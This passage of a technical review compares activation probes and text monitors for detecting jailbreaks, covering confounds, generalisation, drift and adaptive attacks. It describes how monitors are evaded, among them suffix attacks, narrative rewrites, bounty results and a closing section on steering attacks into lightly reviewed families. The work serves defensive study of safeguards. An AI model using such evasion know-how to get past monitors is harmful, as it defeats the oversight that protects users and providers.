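A trained probe is more practical, because it can learn to ignore the topic. In the example, the weights (0, 0, 1, −1) give +1 for role-play and −1 for encoding, whatever the harm type. But if every role-play prompt in the training data asked for fraud and every encoded one for malware, the weights (−1, 1, 0, 0) would separate the two families even more strongly. The probe would then misclassify encoded requests about fraud.

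A jailbreak direction estimated on one harm type can apply to others, at least in a model that reads images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimated a direction from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals in a single harm category. Results on four other categories supported the idea that the change from refusal to jailbreak is similar across categories. This is encouraging for probes that ignore harm type, but the direction separates refusals from successful jailbreaks, so it contains little or no information about the attack technique.

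### What else a classifier could be recognising

Topic is one of several confounds, meaning irrelevant differences that happen to match the labels. Jailbreak families also tend to differ in length, template and source. For instance, a role-play prompt copied from a web forum may be several hundred words long, while an encoded prompt produced by a script may be a single line.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much such differences can contribute. It audits detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.952, which rose by 0.003 when they deleted the rule from the text. The probe had evidently been recognising cases that sounded like violations, regardless of the rule.

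They also scored simpler methods on the task.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text length alone | 0.566 |
| Random directions, with the same search for the best layer | 0.714 |
| Word counts | 0.896 |
| A sentiment direction fitted to film reviews | 0.914 |
| The activation probe | 0.952 |

Chance is 0.5, but the second row shows that searching through layers can make random directions look informative. The sentiment result is a reason for particular caution with jailbreak families, because a prompt for an evil persona is likely to differ in tone from a request for a poem.

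Two further checks by Sadhu and colleagues apply directly to jailbreak research. When the text ended with the rule instead of the case, their probe's score fell to 0.668. This is relevant to Ball and colleagues' work because they took activations at the last token of the instruction, where different templates often end differently. Sadhu and colleagues also held out each of eleven data sources in turn, and the probe averaged 0.728 on the held-out source, the same as word counts.

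Their best control removes the shortcut by design. They wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, with each rule and each case appearing once as a violation and once as compliant, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. A word-count baseline scored exactly 0.500, and the existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Probes trained on the new data reached 0.670 at best. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, which shows the task was solvable.

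Studies of harm probes have found similar shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe's accuracy fell from 99.0% on one set of malicious prompts to 24.4% on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. It attributes the original score mainly to instruction format and trigger words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that probes "only partly" detect more than the wording. Its probes clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat word matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

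Restricting all prompts to the same range of lengths does not ensure that a classifier relies on the model's processing. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) restricted lengths this way in some of its tests. On Llama 2 7B, it found that activations from before the first transformer layer classified prompts as well as those from later layers. The model has done hardly any processing at that point, so the classifier probably needed little beyond the tokens themselves.

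Surface features are sometimes the right evidence for an attack family. Base64, for example, is visible in the text, and a classifier that detects it has identified the technique. But it is a mistake to credit activations with a result that the text alone would also give, or to treat the quirks of one template as features of a whole family.

### A fair test

A fair test would label each prompt by the technique it uses, regardless of the procedure that produced it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) points out that GCG is a way of discovering attacks, and that a prompt it generates might be an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The test should also allow several labels per prompt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives each attack method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations.

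The researchers would then cross every attack family with every harm type and with harmless requests. Each family would need many templates from several sources, with similar lengths and endings across families. Each would also need both successful and failed attempts, or the classifier could tell families apart by whether the model was about to refuse.

Three kinds of held-out data would answer different questions.

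| Left out of training | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Some templates from every family | Whether the classifier recognises the technique in new wording |
| One harm type | Whether it recognises the technique with a new topic |
| One whole family | Whether it labels an unfamiliar technique "unknown" |

The third measures only whether the system recognises a technique as new. Whether a monitor detects new attacks as harmful is a separate question.

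The most important comparison is with a text embedding from a separate model, using the same prompts, splits and kind of classifier. Baselines using word counts, prompt length and random directions would show how much of the score comes from surface differences and from the search for a good layer. The comparison should also include a language model that reads the prompt alongside definitions of the families, because providers could use one for triage. Gao's argument implies that an ideal reader of the full prompt could match any result from activations, so a higher score for activations would show a practical advantage over the particular text readers tested.

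Raw accuracy would be a poor score for the test if some families were much more common than others. In the data for *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51.0% of the adversarial dialogues, so a classifier that always predicted that family would be right about half the time. The same classifier would score only 14% if recall were averaged equally across the seven families.

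Clusters need two measures. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) explains that the silhouette score measures how compact and separate clusters are, without using the true labels. Researchers often take a value above 0.5 as evidence of clustering. The Rand index compares the clusters with the labels by counting the pairs of prompts that both groupings put together or both keep apart. With seven equal families and seven equal clusters, random assignment would score about 0.76, because most pairs are apart in both groupings. The adjusted version corrects for this:

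adjusted Rand index = (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀),

where *R* is the observed index and *R*₀ is its expected value by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Activations that formed neat clusters by harm type would have a high silhouette score but an adjusted Rand index near 0 for attack families.

The number of templates matters more than the number of prompts. If the classifier gets 80% of a family's 200 test prompts right, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, provided the prompts are independent. If those prompts come from only ten templates and the classifier tends to get either all or none of a template's prompts right, the standard error is closer to 13 points. A five-point lead over the text embedding could then easily be due to chance.

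## How well each approach detects attacks it was not trained on

A deployed monitor soon receives attacks that its developers never collected. How much its accuracy falls depends on how these attacks differ from the ones it was trained on. Suppose the publisher trains a monitor on attempts to extract the ending of its unreleased novel, and all of these attempts use a scene in which a character reads the last page aloud. A later attack could differ from them in four ways.

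| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | A lighthouse keeper reads the page to her niece |
| Technique | The request for the ending arrives in Base64 |
| Harm type | A character reads out the novelist's home address |
| Setting | The librarian scene comes after thirty harmless messages, or in the middle of a 500-page manuscript |

Many published tests change several of these at once, so a fall in accuracy often has more than one possible cause.

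### New wording

The mildest test uses new prompts from the source that supplied the training data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* trained its classifiers on a public set of labelled prompts. The jailbreaks in that set and those used for testing came from the same larger collection of prompts found online. A defence built on the classifiers skips the layers where they detect signs of a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless answers intact.

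People copy and edit jailbreaks as they pass them on, so one collection can contain many versions of a template. If a template has ten versions and a researcher puts a random 20% of prompts in the test set, the chance that a given test version has none of the other nine in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A classifier can then score well by recognising templates it saw in training with a few words changed.

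Both sets of prompts also consist mainly of personas, role-play and orders to ignore the rules. Neither includes GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts, so the 78% doesn't measure how well the defence would handle those attacks. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through used personas or role-play, so the defence was unreliable even against techniques that its training data covered well.

Probes can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested whether two harm probes could distinguish between two collections of harmless prompts. A probe that responded only to harm would have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the middle-layer probe scored 0.79 and the early-layer probe scored 0.87. The early-layer probe scored lower, at 0.64, when separating harmful from harmless prompts. If a study takes its jailbreaks from one collection and its harmless prompts from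 another, a probe can score well by recognising the collection, which would not help it detect jailbreaks in live traffic.

This may partly explain why scores fall so much on datasets the probes were not trained on. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other datasets.

Text monitors can also be less accurate on attacks they were not trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 published prompts and 33.8% accurate on 145 prompts written for the study. The gap may exist because the published prompts, or similar ones, were in its training data. But the new prompts also presented harmful requests as professional work, while the published ones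 were openly harmful. Because the two sets differ in both wording and technique, the comparison can't show which contributed more to the drop in accuracy.

Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that detect hijacked AI agents. In a standard evaluation, their median AUROC over six models was 0.99. It fell to 0.87 when the test compared each attack with a clean version of the same conversation, even in applications that the training data covered. Adding matched harmless conversations to the training data raised it to 0.98. The result supports training jailbreak monitors on harmless uses of each technique.

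### New techniques

Kirch and colleagues directly tested how well probes handle new techniques by holding out whole attack methods from training, using a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The probes were at least 70% accurate at predicting whether attempts using familiar methods would succeed, but their average accuracy on held-out methods ranged from about 40% to about 80%, depending on the model and the probe's design. The best results came from Ministral 8B, a model without safety training.

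These figures are weaker evidence about detection than they look, because the test scores whether a probe predicts an attack's success, and a monitor has to flag attacks that fail too. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked on only 14% of requests. A probe that predicted success each time that method was used would be 14% accurate in this test, but as a monitor it would have flagged every attempt.

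*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, measures how well probes and text monitors detect attacks. The team trained its probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, attacks that escalate over several turns, and harmless prompts that included security questions and ordinary traffic. It left very long prompts, published jailbreaks and narrative rewrites out of training, and chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. The text monitors were Gemini models given written instructions but no training for this task. The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed.

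| Attacks | In the probe's training data? | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain requests | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| Escalation over several turns | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | No | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
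| Requests rewritten as narratives | No | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% |

The probe missed fewer harmful requests when a published jailbreak was added to them, although it had never been trained on jailbreaks. The underlying requests were the same, so the jailbreaks evidently raised the probe's score, perhaps because a strange suffix or an order to ignore the rules is itself suspicious. The test did not include harmless requests with the same jailbreaks added, which the probe might also flag.

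Many of these tricks, such as appending a suffix, leave the original request in the prompt. The narratives replace the request with a story, and the probe missed far more of them. New techniques therefore vary widely in how hard they are to detect. Detection also depends heavily on the probe's design. An early design from AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, missed 9.3% of the plain requests but 42.3% of the published jailbreaks.

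Alfano and colleagues found that a probe trained only on direct requests for harmful help could also detect adversarial ones. They trained one probe on sessions with direct requests and another on sessions with adversarial requests, then tested both on new adversarial sessions. The probe trained on direct requests scored 0.910 and the one trained on adversarial requests scored 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same automated campaign produced all the sessions, and all the harm was cyber misuse, so the direct and adversarial sessions differed in little besides the style of request.

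*BASIS* (2026) found similar transfer between types of prompt injection. It trained each probe on one of six types used against Qwen3-8B, and each probe ranked the other five perfectly. Perfect scores should be checked against clean twins, because a probe may have learned something about the conversations rather than the injections. Also, nobody had revised the attacks to evade the probes. Still, detectors of an attack's presence seem to transfer between techniques much better than predictors of its success, at least when the harm type and setting stay the same.

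### New harm types

Evidence on new harm types is much more limited. Google DeepMind's main experiments and all of Reflection AI's are about cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending their probe to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests.

A probe's narrow scope is partly deliberate. A probe for cyber misuse should not flag a question about pathogens, and a provider can run a separate probe for those. The narrow scope becomes a problem when nobody anticipated the harm. A text monitor may then have an advantage, because its language model was trained on text about many kinds of crime. Claude's self-assessments, for example, lost little recall on harm types left out of their training.

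Giving the guarded model a description of the monitoring task could give a probe some of this advantage. Tillman and Mossing report that probes combined with such a description generalised well. A provider could then change the description when a new harm appeared, but would still have to check that the old probe worked with the new description.

### New settings

Training a probe on one kind of attack does not guarantee good results on new attacks of that kind. Google DeepMind trained its probe on multi-turn attacks, but it still missed almost twice as many new ones as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 63.3% of the new attacks. Another that used the highest moving average missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. All the false-positive rates for that test are multiples of 1/61, which suggests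 that it contained only 61 harmless conversations, so differences of a few percentage points in those rates mean little.

The preferred probe did much better on very long prompts, which were absent from its training data. However, the team had designed it with long prompts in mind, which they could not have done for a setting they didn't foresee. Long prompts were also difficult for some text monitors, and Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks in them.

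McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a larger difference between training and test data, using probes that detect high-stakes conversations, which are not necessarily jailbreaks. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six real-world datasets, including medical transcripts, discussions of mental health and conversations in which a model used tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, they detected only about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with about 55% for a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

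A few labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probes substantially. With 32 examples, the average AUROC rose to 0.94. With 256, it exceeded 0.97, which was better than every text monitor in the comparison, including the 70-billion-parameter one. McKenzie and colleagues had removed training examples that word counts could easily classify, but one of the original probes still rated a message about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes.

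Alfano and colleagues also found that data from the intended setting mattered more than most other changes. A probe trained only on their synthetic campaign scored 0.698 on sessions from deployments and outside vendors. A probe trained on a mixture of all three sources, with slightly fewer labelled passages, scored 0.836 on the same sessions. By contrast, a probe trained on simulated tools scored 0.892 on sessions with real tools, almost as high as a probe trained on real tools, which scored 0.903.

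A threshold chosen in one setting can also flag a different share of harmless sessions in another. Alfano and colleagues set their main probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the synthetic campaign, 6.9% from deployments and 19.3% from the security company Gray Swan, though the last figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. An operator who expected 5% everywhere could have many more sessions to review than planned.

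### Reflection AI's probe against text monitors

One of the most detailed published comparisons with text monitors covers the Iris Cyber Probe, a recurrent probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's Beam model. The main test used 6,282 sessions that were absent from the training data but came from the same kinds of sources, so it mostly tests new wording. Two further tests changed the setting, one by using real coding sessions, all harmless, and the other by using isolated requests from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. The table compares the probe with the text monitor built on Kimi K3, using thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

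| Test | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's lead of 20 points on passages almost disappeared for whole sessions. A harmful session contained nearly nine harmful passages on average, and flagging any one of them was enough to flag the session. The probe's main advantage was in identifying which passages were harmful, especially those the model wrote. Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of passages in which the model gave harmful help, while the probe caught 94.7% and 92.4%.

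The probe also flagged more harmless passages than Kimi K3 did, so part of its lead came from a looser threshold. But it still led when the two were compared over the same range of false-positive rates, up to 10%, where it scored 0.884 on passages and Kimi K3 scored 0.781. Most of the probe's false flags were in sessions that contained real harm. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages in those sessions, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless ones.

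A larger limitation is that the probe was trained specifically for this task, while the text monitors were not. The same procedure produced the probe's training labels and the test labels, so the probe could learn how that procedure labels borderline cases. Kimi K3 had only a written policy with 42 detailed questions, and it judged each passage once, with little reasoning. The comparison did not include a text model fine-tuned on the same labels, which would have been a fairer baseline.

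The probe relied on familiar data. When trained only on synthetic sessions, it scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor sessions, well below Kimi K3's average of about 0.80 for requests and model help in the full test. The comparison is loose because the full test includes synthetic sessions, which were easier for the probe and may have been easier for Kimi K3 too. Still, it suggests that a provider with little data from its own service should not expect the probe's 20-point lead.

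The probe and the text monitors were also scored differently. In the main test, the text monitors received each passage with its boundaries marked, which a live monitor would not have. In the coding sessions, the text monitors had separate thresholds for whole sessions, while the probe scored every token in sessions of up to about a million tokens. The probe's 0.56% is therefore a good result for continuous monitoring, even though Kimi K3's 0.03% is lower.

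The results on isolated requests are stronger evidence against probes. The probe had the highest AUROC over all thresholds (0.962), but all three text monitors did better at false-positive rates below 10%. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged two harmless requests. If one security question in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 19% of GLM's. Two false positives are too few to give a precise rate, but the other two text monitors each flagged only one harmless request.

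Together, the tests support using the probe to locate harm in long sessions and a text monitor to judge isolated requests. The probe also flagged most of the successful attacks when they were replayed, but the attackers had never had to evade it.

### Attacks that change over months

Even a monitor trained on data from its own service goes out of date as people find new jailbreaks. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect on text monitors, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled more often from templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes, to imitate how people choose a jailbreak. They combined almost every jailbreak with a different harmful request, so a detector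 could not succeed by memorising the requests.

Llama 3.2 3B was fine-tuned to classify prompts, using human labels from the first month, and then left unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. At a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, its recall over the whole dataset was 95.8%.

Retraining the detector every week on new human labels raised its recall to 99.7%. Self-training did just as well with no new human labels. In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct. This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each detector to recognise most of the following week's jailbreaks.

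Self-training needs enough human-labeled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues used human labels from only the first week, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

Another experiment kept the language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. This is close to a linear probe, although the activations come from a separate model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier's recall was 96.4% without retraining, 99.9% when retrained with weekly human labels, and 95.6% when retrained with its own labels. An activation probe might therefore adapt well to new attacks if people label them, but self-training could make it worse.

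Gradual change is also the easier case. The dataset contains only single prompts that people wrote by hand, and old templates keep appearing after new ones are introduced. The weekly retrained detector missed most successful attacks from two automated techniques absent from the dataset. Among prompts that obtained harmful answers, it flagged 14% of those with GCG suffixes and 10% of those from AutoDAN. In a live service, self-training would have added most of these attacks to the next training set as harmless prompts.

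Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that looks for what a jailbreak does. It has three steps:

1. It selects prompts that received a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into that text and sends the results to a small model.

The monitor classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five types of harm. Among prompts that had obtained harmful answers, it caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, compared with 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset, where its false-positive rate was 1%. It can act only after the model has answered, which is early enough for a review queue.

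### A correct flag with no correct family

Neither probes nor text monitors are generally better at detecting unfamiliar attacks. For both kinds of monitor, the most consistent improvement came from using labelled examples of the new attacks or the new setting.

An attack-family label may be less reliable than the harm score on attacks that were not in the training data. An unfamiliar jailbreak often involves a familiar kind of harm, which can be enough to raise the score. Google DeepMind's probe flagged 97.6% of the published jailbreaks without having trained on any. If the team had also trained the probe to label attack families using the same data, it could not have labeled those jailbreaks correctly, because the data contained no examples of their techniques.

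Unless the family classifier can output "unknown", it would mislabel an attack that uses a technique it was not trained on, possibly with high confidence. The harm score can't reveal this mistake, because it may be high for both familiar and unfamiliar techniques.

A language model that reads the prompt has the practical advantage of being able to describe a technique the provider has no label for, such as "asks for the recipe as a crossword". An analyst can then decide whether the technique belongs to a new family of attacks. None of these detection studies measured how accurate such descriptions would be.

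Piet and colleagues' second monitor instead gives an analyst the text around the harmful request, along with evidence that the same text works for several types of harm. The analyst still has to name the technique. The step that separates the request from the surrounding text also sometimes fails when part of the prompt is nonsense, as with GCG suffixes.

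## What happens when attackers adapt to the monitor

A jailbreak that the monitor's developers have never seen is still a fairly mild test, because it doesn't change in response to the monitor. An attacker can revise a jailbreak after the monitor blocks it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. For example, if the publisher's chatbot blocks the librarian scene, the reader can change the scene and try again until something gets through or the publisher closes the account.

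Claims about robustness rest on three kinds of test, and only one of them involves adaptation to the monitor.

| Test | What the attacker could react to | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of old attacks | Nothing in the system under test | Whether the monitor recognises attacks that already exist |
| Replay | The model, but not the monitor | How many recorded successes the monitor would have flagged |
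| Live adaptive test | The model and the monitor together | How hard it is to get past the whole system |

Published tests described as adaptive may not involve an attacker that responds to the monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses the term "adaptive red teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for its narrative rewrites. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those narratives in a single attempt, without feedback from the probes, so the miss rates on them are results on a fixed set of prompts. The team had first tried letting an attacker model revise its prompts using feedback, and found that this was not significantly better.

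In 2025 Anthropic tested monitors that reuse the guarded model's computation. The test prompts came from outside testers who had written them while attacking other classifiers, so they were adapted to those classifiers but not to the monitors. The best monitor slightly outperformed a standalone classifier that added about 25% to the computation, but the researchers advised adaptive red-teaming before taking such figures at face value.

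### Replaying attacks against the Iris Cyber Probe

Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, revises its attacks as it goes. It made 15,507 attacks on Reflection AI's Beam model to elicit 88 harmful behaviours while the Iris Cyber Probe was not running, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues then ran the probe on the recorded successes, using the 5% threshold from the probe's main test. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before Beam began to answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged successes, or 0.56% of all attacks.

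The probe was less effective when results are counted by behaviour rather than by attack. Without the probe, only 8% of Shade's attacks succeeded, but it made about 176 attacks per behaviour and so obtained 77 of the 88 behaviours at least once. With the probe, 16 behaviours were still reachable through at least one unflagged attack. The probe therefore removed 93% of the successes but only 79% of the reachable behaviours. The second figure matters more when an attacker wants one particular behaviour and is willing to keep trying.

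Alfano and colleagues say that the replay does not measure adaptation, because Shade received no feedback from the probe. Once an attack worked on Beam, nothing prompted Shade to change it, even if the probe would have flagged it. If the probe had been blocking answers, the 1,195 attacks it flagged would have failed, and Shade could have revised them. The 16 behaviours are therefore probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what an adaptive attacker could reach.

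The replay is more realistic for a probe that only sends flags to a review queue, because attackers get no immediate feedback in either case.

### Paying people to break the system

Anthropic has run live adaptive tests since its first text classifiers. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge that HackerOne organised in February 2025, with eight levels that each had a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over a week, 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. According to HackerOne, four teams shared $55,000 for jailbreaks that worked on all or nearly all the questions, or for finding several different jailbreaks.

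Cunningham and colleagues report four later campaigns in which testers attacked successive systems through an API and could revise their attacks after seeing the responses. A high-risk vulnerability was a single attack that got the system to answer at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
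|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage text cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the counts are tiny, and the intervals, which treat discoveries as independent random events, overlap heavily. If the system with probes were as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would average 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries and would make one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the text cascade, they would make one or none about 48% of the time. The campaigns therefore provide hardly any evidence that adding a probe made the cascade harder to beat, though they suggest that the large saving in computation did not greatly reduce robustness.

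The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, since one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with probes. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no other system went as long before its first. This comparison slightly overstates the newest system's advantage, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a lone discovery, even if each is equally hard.

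Conditions also changed between campaigns. The four systems guarded three Claude models. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and stopped counting their queries against limited credits. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. Better information and free queries should have helped the testers, which would make the lower rates more impressive. But the new questions may have been harder, and testers had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six questions.

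The table also omits the most capable attackers. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage text cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't name these experts or say how many queries they made, and they report no equivalent attempt on the system with probes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes another form of outside testing, in which the company gave US and British government teams access to its systems at various stages of development.

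Evading a monitor can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one evasive attack and to 32.3% under another. An unflagged jailbreak may therefore yield poor answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Attackers can also exploit bugs in the surrounding software without fooling the classifier. Anthropic found during development and testing that such bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. Even an accurate probe doesn't help if a bug stops its score from reaching the program that blocks the answer.

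### When the attacker is automated

A result measured in hours of human effort goes out of date as automated attackers improve. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three classifier generations. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

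智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more figures for the system, Anvil. In one biology bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In cybersecurity tests, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In a test for leaks of a model's private reasoning, Anvil needed 435 queries to find the first substantial leak, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

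The discovery rate per query therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the strength of the defence. If an automated attacker had the same 235-fold advantage against the system with probes, the rate would rise from one discovery in 198,000 queries to one in about 840. That advantage comes from a different task and might not carry over. Anthropic's update doesn't separate classifiers that use probes from those that don't, so it can't show which kind resisted attacks better.

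Other companies' automated attackers are improving too. With up to 256 queries per objective, Alfano and colleagues' attacker obtained harmful help from Beam on 84 of 100 objectives, compared with 54 for the older PAIR method.

### Are activations harder to fool than text?

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, reports that activation monitors withstood attacks better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. It also found that their errors were uncorrelated, and recommends combining the two kinds of monitor. These findings would fit the argument from the hydrochloric acid riddle that a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer usefully.

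Later evidence makes it hard to treat this as a general property of activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that JBShield, an activation-based detector that had seemed very strong, did not withstand an attacker who knew how it worked. Reading activations is evidently not enough by itself. The 2024 ranking could still be right, because Derya and Sunar did not compare JBShield with a text monitor against the same kind of attacker.

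They then built a replacement, called RTV. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at several layers and token positions, which gives a fingerprint of 15 numbers. It flags prompts whose fingerprints are unusual, using the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *x* is the prompt's fingerprint, *μ* is the average fingerprint of a reference group, and Σ records how the numbers vary together in that group. Suppose two of the numbers each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, though neither number is unusual alone. RTV can thus detect when layers disagree in a way that they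 rarely do on ordinary prompts.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on the attack that had beaten JBShield. But that attack was aimed at JBShield, so the result doesn't show how RTV performs when attackers adapt to it. Derya and Sunar tested this separately by giving an attacker full knowledge of RTV. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

That is a good result against an unusually well-informed attacker, and customers of a closed service would have much less information. However, the test covered only automated suffix attacks. Derya and Sunar also cite work in which Bailey and colleagues bypassed other activation-based detectors, including ones that used the Mahalanobis distance.

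Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that its methods, both probes and cascades, "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". It cites work by Nasr and colleagues arguing that a significant reduction may be extremely difficult or impossible. Combining monitors whose errors are uncorrelated helps against attacks that aren't designed to evade them, but an attacker who adapts to the combined verdict searches for prompts that both monitors miss.

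Text monitors have not clearly done better than probes. Experts beat Anthropic's two-stage text cascade, and Claude's self-assessments stopped only a minority of determined attacks when used as a live filter. No published test has run the same live attack campaign against a probe and a text monitor with similar training, so it is still unclear which resists adaptation better.

A monitor may still be useful even if a persistent attacker can eventually evade it. The preferred probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* missed 2.4% of published jailbreaks. If each attempt independently had that chance of evading the monitor, an attacker would be flagged about 41 times on average before the first miss. A skilled attacker would learn from each failure and need fewer attempts, but a provider that monitors accounts as well as single exchanges would usually have some warning.

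### Caught but misfiled

Sorting attacks into families is probably easier to defeat than detecting them, because the monitor can flag an attack and still assign it to the wrong family.

A simple probe shows why changing the jailbreak family assigned to a prompt can be easier than avoiding the flag. Suppose one number in an activation vector measures harm and another separates role-play from encoding, with positive values meaning role-play. Both decision boundaries are at zero, and a flagged prompt has a harm score of 6 and a family score of 1. To avoid the flag, the attacker has to lower the harm score by 6, which may mean giving up some of the harmful content. Lowering the family score by slightly more than 1 changes the assigned family and leaves the harm score the same. With seven families there are more boundaries nearby, and the attacker may not care which one the prompt crosses.

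Attackers would have a reason to get their prompts grouped into the wrong family if reviewers checked some families less closely than others. If staff sample a few dozen flags from a popular role-playing game and clear the rest, an attack grouped with that game is almost as likely to escape review as one the monitor missed.

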